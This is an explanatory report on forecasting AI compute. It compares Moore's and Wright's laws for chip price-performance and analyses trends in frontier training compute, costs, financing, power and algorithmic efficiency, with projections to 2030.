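The choice of rule can matter a lot when forecasting AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 met the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

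With price-performance growing 1.49 times a year and output 2.5 times, Sahal's identity gives:

*b* = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.399 / 0.916 ≈ 0.435

On this estimate, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost of computing by 26%. Moore's law and Wright's law give the same cost forecasts as long as output keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

Suppose annual growth in output drops to a factor of 1.5. Moore's law still predicts that price-performance will grow by a factor of 1.49 a year. Wright's law predicts growth by a factor of 1.5^0.435, or 1.19, a year once cumulative output is also growing at the slower rate.

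That adjustment takes several years, because output in the first years of slower growth is still large relative to the existing total. If output has been growing 2.5 times a year, the total made so far equals 1.67 times the latest year's output. If growth then slows to 1.5 times a year, cumulative output still grows 1.9 times in the first year. Under Wright's law, price-performance would therefore grow 1.32 times in that year, falling to 1.21 times by the fifth.

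The table compares the rules after such a slowdown. It also includes a mixed rule that weights time and experience equally, based on the wartime evidence. The mixed rule is only an illustration, because nobody has established that this split applies to AI chips.

| Rule | Growth in the first year | Long-run growth per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.49× | 1.49× | 7.3× |
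| Equal mix | 1.40× | 1.33× | 4.7× |
| Wright's law | 1.32× | 1.19× | 3.0× |

The two rules' forecasts differ by only 13% after one year, which is less than the typical error of a one-year forecast in the transistor example, but by a factor of 2.4 after five years. The choice of rule therefore matters most to forecasters who look several years ahead and expect output to depart from its trend.

The value of *b* is uncertain because it depends on which growth rate is used as a proxy for growth in cumulative output. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7 times. Using the stock gives a *b* of 0.36. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 gives 0.33, and a longer series for Nvidia chips alone, which grew 2.3 times a year from 2019, gives 0.48. With these values, price-performance would grow about 1.15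 to 1.21 times a year in the long run, after the slowdown.

Recent AI chip data also fit Wright's law poorly over short periods. Price-performance barely rose during the sixfold surge in output, and began rising faster only after output growth had slowed. Wright's law would predict the opposite order. New chip generations arrive in steps, and sellers can charge more when demand surges, so prices need not follow manufacturing costs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that very large investments in computing raise the cost of each additional unit, because chip suppliers cannot expand quickly. Wright's law is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a sudden change in demand, though none of this contradicts it over a decade.

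### Which unit to count

Wright counted aeroplanes, which changed little from one year to the next, whereas a new AI chip can do many times the work of an old one. The calculation above measures output in computing power, which equals spending on chips multiplied by price-performance. Any improvement in price-performance therefore both lowers the cost of each unit of computing power and raises the measured output.

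The overlap can produce a learning curve even when there is no learning. If buyers spend the same amount on chips every year, and discoveries outside the industry multiply computing power per dollar by 1.49 a year, then output in computing power also grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Wright's law then fits with *b* = 1. An analyst would conclude that each doubling of production halves the cost, although production had no effect on it.

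Counting output in constant dollars removes the overlap. Dividing growth in computing power by growth in price-performance, 2.5 / 1.49, gives growth in spending of about 1.68 times a year, and the exponent becomes:

*b* = ln 1.49 / ln 1.68 ≈ 0.77

Each doubling of cumulative spending now goes with a 41% fall in the cost of computing, compared with 26% for each doubling of the cumulative computing power bought. Both figures come from the same data. The first is larger because cumulative spending takes longer to double, so costs fall further in that time.

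During steady growth, both units give the same forecast if the analyst uses one consistently, but mixing them changes the result. For example, applying the dollar exponent of 0.77 to computing power output that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year would predict that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.37 a year instead of 1.19.

The 0.77 figure also assumes that cumulative spending grows at the same rate as annual spending, which is not yet true. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending on AI chips rose 63% in 2025, but the total spent since the start of 2023 grew by a factor of 2.2 because earlier spending was so low. Using the growth of that total lowers *b* to about 0.5. Counting chips instead of dollars would raise *b*, because chip prices have risen and the number of chips has grown more slowly than spending. A learning rate for AI chips is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is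 given.

### Claims about the whole cost of training

Some investors apply Wright's law to the entire cost of training an AI model, not just the chips. ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) put the improvement in training costs at 50 times the pace of Moore's law. Because this is so much faster than the decline in hardware costs, it must come mainly from better algorithms, software and data. These are not made in units, so it is unclear what their cumulative production would mean.

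Several quantities could serve as cumulative production in Wright's law. This comparison assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. The table shows the resulting exponent for each quantity, assuming its cumulative total grows at the rate shown. The last column shows the yearly fall in cost that Wright's law would predict if that growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year.

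| Measure of production | Growth per year | *b* | Fall in cost after slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× | 1.63 | 1.94-fold |
| Spending on frontier training runs | 3.5× | 1.20 | 1.62-fold |
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5× | 0.93 | 1.46-fold |

All three measures have grown roughly exponentially, so all three would fit past costs. A good fit is not evidence that any of them drives the decline. To test the claim, an analyst would have to choose the measure in advance and check whether training costs followed it when its growth sped up or slowed down.

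Some version of the claim is plausible, because developers learn from the models they train and larger budgets pay for more experiments. But a method discovered at one laboratory can spread through publications and staff moves, and a newcomer can then use it without having trained any models. Such progress depends on research across the field, so a count of chips or training runs is only a rough measure of it.

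A learning curve for chips does not necessarily apply to the servers, networks and data centres that Epoch AI's chip prices exclude. Construction and electricity may become cheaper much more slowly than computing, or not at all.

Both rules forecast only the price of computing, not how much developers will spend on it, which also depends on how much they buy. If the price halves and developers buy twice as much, spending stays the same, but if they buy four times as much, it doubles. Wright's law cannot predict which will happen, because it needs the quantity as an input.

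Cost curves alone cannot explain how much companies spend on AI compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's as growing threefold. General progress in chips cannot account for the difference, since both companies benefit from it. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast that spending on AI infrastructure will approach $1.5 trillion in 2030. Such a forecast depends on how much customers will pay for AI and how much investors will lend, and a cost curve includes neither.

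## Frontier training compute and the spending behind it

Forecasting training compute from predicted chip prices also requires predicting how much developers will spend. Spending on training runs has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, and it accounts for most of the growth in frontier training compute. Epoch AI usually counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

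### Estimating a model's training compute

Leading developers now rarely publish their models' training compute, so outsiders estimate it from other facts. If they know a model's size and how much text it trained on, they can count the arithmetic directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To predict a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives:

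6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the model at 3 × 10²³. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts in the calculation. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the computing a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning.

If a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its data, outsiders can start from the hardware:

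training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI names Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had the computing power of about 200,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If xAI used all of it at 35% of peak speed, the run would have taken:

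(5 × 10²⁶) / (200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

That is plausible for a model released in July 2025. But the same run would have taken 58 days at 50% utilisation and 146 days at 20%, so an outsider who has to guess both a run's length and its utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its training compute estimates "confident" if they are thought accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Errors of this size affect the growth rate less than they affect a single model's estimate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 4.3 times a year. If the Grok 4 figure is three times too high, the true rate was 3.4, and if it is three times too low, the rate was 5.3.

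Models missing from the data are a more serious problem. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If developers keep their largest runs secret, measured growth will slow even if actual growth does not. Current estimates of growth therefore describe the years up to early 2025 much better than the period since.

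### The measured trend

OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez drew attention to the subject with *AI and Compute* (2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The largest system in their analysis was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, much as Moore's law would predict. The doubling time then fell to about six months as researchers took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A third era began in late 2015, when companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than was usual at the time. Compute for these models grew more slowly.

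Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. The table compares the results.

| Study and models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | Up to 2010 | 1.5× | 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, deep learning | 2010–2022 | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
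| Epoch AI, frontier models | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Frontier training compute grew faster before 2018 than after it. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers could at first scale up quickly by using more of the hardware they already had, but training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. The size of the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are included. Epoch AI left both out as atypical because most of their compute went on simulating games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 to 3.3 times a year.

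Growth in training compute later slowed for language models too. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between 2017 and 2024, but growth among the largest slowed to about 5 times a year around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. In both cases, extrapolating from the catch-up phase would have predicted far too much compute.

The 5-fold annual growth rate has a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At 5-fold a year, training compute grows about 15,600-fold in six years, whereas Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives 8-fold growth. A forecast based on Moore's law alone would miss nearly four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

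### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

In another analysis, Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into its physical components.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in total compute, because Epoch AI did not have every figure for every model. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had data on it for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

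Faster chips are not necessarily cheaper per operation, so this split does not show how much of the growth came from spending. The first two rows give a better indication when multiplied together, because the number of chips times the length of the run is the total chip-hours, which grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year. If an hour on whichever chip was current at the time had always cost the same, spending would have grown at that rate too.

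### What a training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs for 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023. Their preferred method charges each run for electricity and for the value that its hardware loses during the run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear:

hardware cost of run ≈ value per chip at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

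A year has 8,760 hours, and a decline of 28% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.32. By this method, training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Estimates of training cost depend heavily on the method. Cottier and colleagues put the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, but the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the hardware's lost value. The growth rate depends less on the method, as purchase costs and rental-based costs both grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs are uncertain, raised the preferred estimate of growth to about a factor of 3 a year.

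Under this method, the same run appears to cost more when chips improve faster, because existing chips lose value sooner. Using the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance since 2023 would raise the hardware charge by about a quarter.

Developers have also made individual training runs longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025. With runs lengthening 1.4 times a year, the cost per run would grow about 2.7 times a year, within the range Cottier and colleagues reported.

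### How much of the growth comes from spending

More recent figures on Epoch AI's dashboard put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Combined with price-performance growth of 1.49 times, this gives the 5.2-fold growth in compute calculated earlier. Spending's share in logarithmic terms is:

ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 / 1.65 ≈ 76%

Cheaper computing accounts for the other 24%. These shares are approximate because the series cover different years. The price-performance series also covers only chips, which made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy in Cottier and colleagues' breakdown. Other server parts and networking made up most of the rest, and their prices may not fall at the same rate.

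Spending accounts for a smaller share of compute growth in older data. If costs grew 2.4 times a year and frontier compute 4.2 times, spending accounts for 61% of the growth. The training compute bought per dollar must then have risen 75% a year, more than the 31% to 41% that studies of chip prices found over similar periods. Lower-precision arithmetic and better utilisation probably explain much of the gap. A forecaster can reasonably attribute between 60% and 75% of past growth to spending.

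It is less clear whether costs are still growing 3.5 times a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive known training run, and finds that it rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is a doubling each year, while growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a 65-fold rise. The comparison could understate the growth if GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time or if more expensive runs have gone unreported. But if costs are only doubling each year, training compute is growing about 3 times a year instead of 5.

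### Experiments, staff and inference

All these figures describe the final training run, which is only part of what a developer spends. Developers also pay for the experiments, failed attempts and tests that come before it. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. For GPT-4, they estimated hardware costs of $90 million for all of development, compared with $40 million for the final run, including energy. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, including the value of shares granted to employees.

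The final run's share may have shrunk since then. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs or serving users. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion that year on compute for research and training. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably cost somewhat less to train than the $500 million Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its final run took at most about a tenth of that $5 billion.

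A company's total compute bill also includes inference and can be far larger than the cost of any training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A forecaster cannot convert such a total into training compute without knowing how the company divides it. That division can change quickly, because a company can often switch chips from serving customers to running experiments from one month to the next.

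### When a newer flagship used less compute

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a developer changing how it uses its compute. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total research compute probably rose, with spending on it projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

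Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, with the post-training methods for reasoning that appeared around September 2024, developers could cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. Before then, they had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

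OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because every post-training experiment is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside OpenAI, but its account fits what other developers did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which amounts to growth of at most 1.6 times a year. The largest models kept growing faster but were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

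The 5-fold trend describes the largest models. For a time these were not the most capable ones, so a forecaster should not assume that the trend describes both groups.

The saving from post-training is hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by more than five. Epoch AI therefore expected the old trend to return, "though perhaps not for long".

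If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Leaving it out understates the compute needed to produce the smaller model.

### Revenue and borrowing

Developers pay for compute with revenue, investors' money and debt. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Its operating loss for 2025 was still more than $8 billion (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). Its finances had improved by the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945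 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

This growth makes the compute bills easier to believe, but the company still depends on further growth. The headline $518 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure.

Both companies mostly rent their computing from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which must pay for data centres in advance. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, these companies as a group can increase spending faster than their cash flow grows only by drawing on savings, selling shares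 or borrowing.

Hyperscalers are already borrowing heavily. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, which also includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

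Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is more optimistic, based on nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support for about $15 billion of loans to build five data centres.

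The case shows that lenders will finance very large projects for a young company. It is weaker evidence that they would do so without guarantees, or keep doing so in a downturn. Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI could reduce their income at the same time as Anthropic had trouble paying. Financing looks unlikely to slow the growth of training compute in the next year or so, but if it does, the slowdown could be abrupt.

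### Power, construction time and run length

Energy accounted for only 2% to 6% of development costs in Cottier and colleagues' four detailed cases, so developers can afford far more of it, but getting it quickly is difficult. The power needed to train frontier models has doubled each year, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI computing's total power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and it has forecast more than 10 by 2027.

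A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion and takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will be ready by early 2028 should already be under way. This makes construction plans a useful check on forecasts for that period. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now leads with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling about every 11 months, much slower than the recent pace.

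A 100-day run using all of Hyperion at 35% utilisation would use about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the same date. Developers could close this gap with lower-precision arithmetic, longer runs or several linked sites. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, and OpenAI has done the same with GPT-4.5.

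Longer runs can help only for so long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date. An earlier start gives it more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If the effective training speed available at the start grows by a factor of *h* a year, a run lasting *L* years achieves effective compute proportional to:

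*L* × *h*^(−*L*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1 / ln *h*. If chips get 1.41 times faster each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, *h* is 4.2 and the best length is about eight months. If the number of chips also grows 1.69 times a year, the best length falls to about six months. Developers can add chips or change methods partway through, so these are not strict limits.

The length of training runs has recently grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, a three-month run would lengthen to eight months in about three years. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute that had been growing by a factor of 5 a year would grow by a factor of only 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

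### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends in training compute, cost and data centre power as "set to continue through 2030". The table shows what different growth rates would imply by mid-2030, starting from Grok 4 (July 2025), which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about $500 million to train. It assumes that price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Growth in training compute | Largest run in mid-2030 | Cost of that run |
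|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $17 billion |
| 4× a year | 5.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $70 billion |
| 5× a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | $213 billion |

These costs cover only the energy used and the value the hardware loses during the run. Buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times as much in Cottier and colleagues' data, though the owner could use it for other work afterwards.

The best argument for continued growth is that final training runs still use little of developers' computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, these could perform 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, so a run the size of Grok 4 would use less than 3% of the total. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold each year and its largest run grows fivefold, that share will still be under 10% after five years. Epoch AI has pointed out that infrastructure kept expanding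 while training runs grew slowly, which leaves room for runs to catch up rapidly.

That argument requires the leading companies' total compute to keep growing about fourfold a year, but the world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock by increasing their share of it, which was between 15% and 20% at the end of that year. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, after which they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

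To keep up 4-fold annual growth from then on, the whole industry would have to accelerate. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending would need to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030. Gross world product today is somewhat more than $100 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this much only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

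Serving paying customers will also compete with training for chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. High demand brings in revenue that can pay for later training runs, but it also raises the cost of setting chips aside for months to train a new model.

A reasonable central assumption is that frontier training compute will grow by a factor of 4 to 5 a year until about 2028, since much of the construction this requires is under way and developers can give final training runs a larger share of their compute. After that, a factor closer to 3 fits the limits on run length and global supply better. A higher rate would be reasonable for a forecaster who expects AI to speed up the economy substantially before 2030, and a lower one for a forecaster who expects lenders to pull back. Even if spending on new chips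 stopped growing, though, the world's stock of compute would keep growing for several years.

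## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated

Analysts can count training compute, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how capable the resulting models are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth not explained by labour and capital. Any error in a model's estimated compute or measured capability therefore becomes an error in the efficiency estimate.

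Algorithmic efficiency can be defined using a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. Models that share the same methods but use different amounts of compute form a rising curve. Better methods or data shift the curve to the left, because a model then needs less compute to reach a given capability. The size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explained the definition this way in a 2026 essay and noted that it assumes the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so no single number describes it.

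Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ by an order of magnitude. They differ partly because analysts are measuring two different things.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the best models at a given time. To measure frontier progress, an analyst has to know how last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute. Developers rarely run that experiment, so analysts usually extrapolate from smaller models.

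Catch-up progress and frontier progress can differ a lot. Suppose the best model of one year takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a year later another developer matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP. Catch-up progress is then tenfold. If the best model of the second year takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the first year's methods would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to equal it, frontier progress is only threefold.

One reason to expect catch-up to be faster is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, using about 3% of its training compute. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger one to imitate. Followers also know that their target is achievable, and they can often find out how the leader reached it.

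### Lines through models of equal capability

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a level of capability and find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The analyst then plots these models' compute against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in 2020. They retrained later image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. They ran the training themselves, so they knew how much compute it used. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) cites a second result from the same work. On a translation test, a model from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute. This is a gain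 of 3.9 times a year, so the rate for one task is evidently a poor guide to the rate for another.

The best-known estimate for recent language models comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. He fitted a line for each of a dozen capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that he weighted by judgement. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

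The range is so wide because each of Scher's lines is based on very few models, at most eight and in several cases two or three. One of these lines falls 30,000-fold a year. The median is less sensitive to individual models. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a great deal of compute, the median stayed at 16, while the weighted average fell from 57 to 44.

Estimating a trend from models released close together can be badly misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through the two models implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold each month, or about 244 million times (5¹²) a year. Progress was not that fast, and the estimate is wrong because it counts a difference in how the two companies chose to use their compute as a change over time.

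Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable result. Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and score among older GPT models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved by 2 to 5 times a year.

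Errors in compute estimates also matter less over long periods. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, and the compute estimates for two models a year apart could each be wrong by a factor of three. The measured change could be anything from a threefold loss to a 27-fold gain. Over three years, the same errors would change the yearly rate by at most a factor of about two.

The method is also biased. The first model on a line is included because it came first, but each later model is included because its compute estimate is low. A later model is therefore more likely to appear on the line if analysts have underestimated its compute, which makes progress look faster than it was.

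### A scaling law with time terms

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used a statistical model, which draws on every model in the data and not only those that set a record. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on, and added terms for the passage of time:

*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−α_year × (*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−β_year × (*Y* − *Y*₀))

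The terms have the following meanings:

- *L* is the model's average loss per token on a benchmark text.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow.
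- *Y* is the model's publication date and *Y*₀ is a reference year. The rates α_year and β_year set how quickly the two losses shrink over time when *N* and *D* stay the same.

The time terms represent algorithmic progress. A later publication date lowers the loss just as a larger model or more data would, so time can be converted into an equivalent increase in either. The number of months in which better methods do as much good as doubling the parameters is:

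*T_N* = 12 × ln 2 × α / α_year

The corresponding figure for data, *T_D*, uses β and β_year. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up:

1 / *T_C* = 1 / *T_N* + 1 / *T_D*

For example, if algorithmic progress were equivalent to doubling parameters every 24 months and data every 12 months, it would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version sets *E* to zero, because they could not determine it from the data, and gives each benchmark its own *A* and *B*. With this version, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved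 every 8.4 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

The first edition of the paper gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. In the later conference edition, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. The wider interval is better to use because it reflects updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the narrower interval.

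The main statistical difficulty is that newer models have both better methods and more compute, so the two influences grew together, as with Moore's law and Wright's law. Long extrapolations are also doubtful. The central estimate implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

### Estimates from capability scores and time horizons

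To include some of the gains from post-training, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the capability scores that underlie the ECI, before Epoch AI rescales them. They assumed a straight line between capability, *C*, and the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

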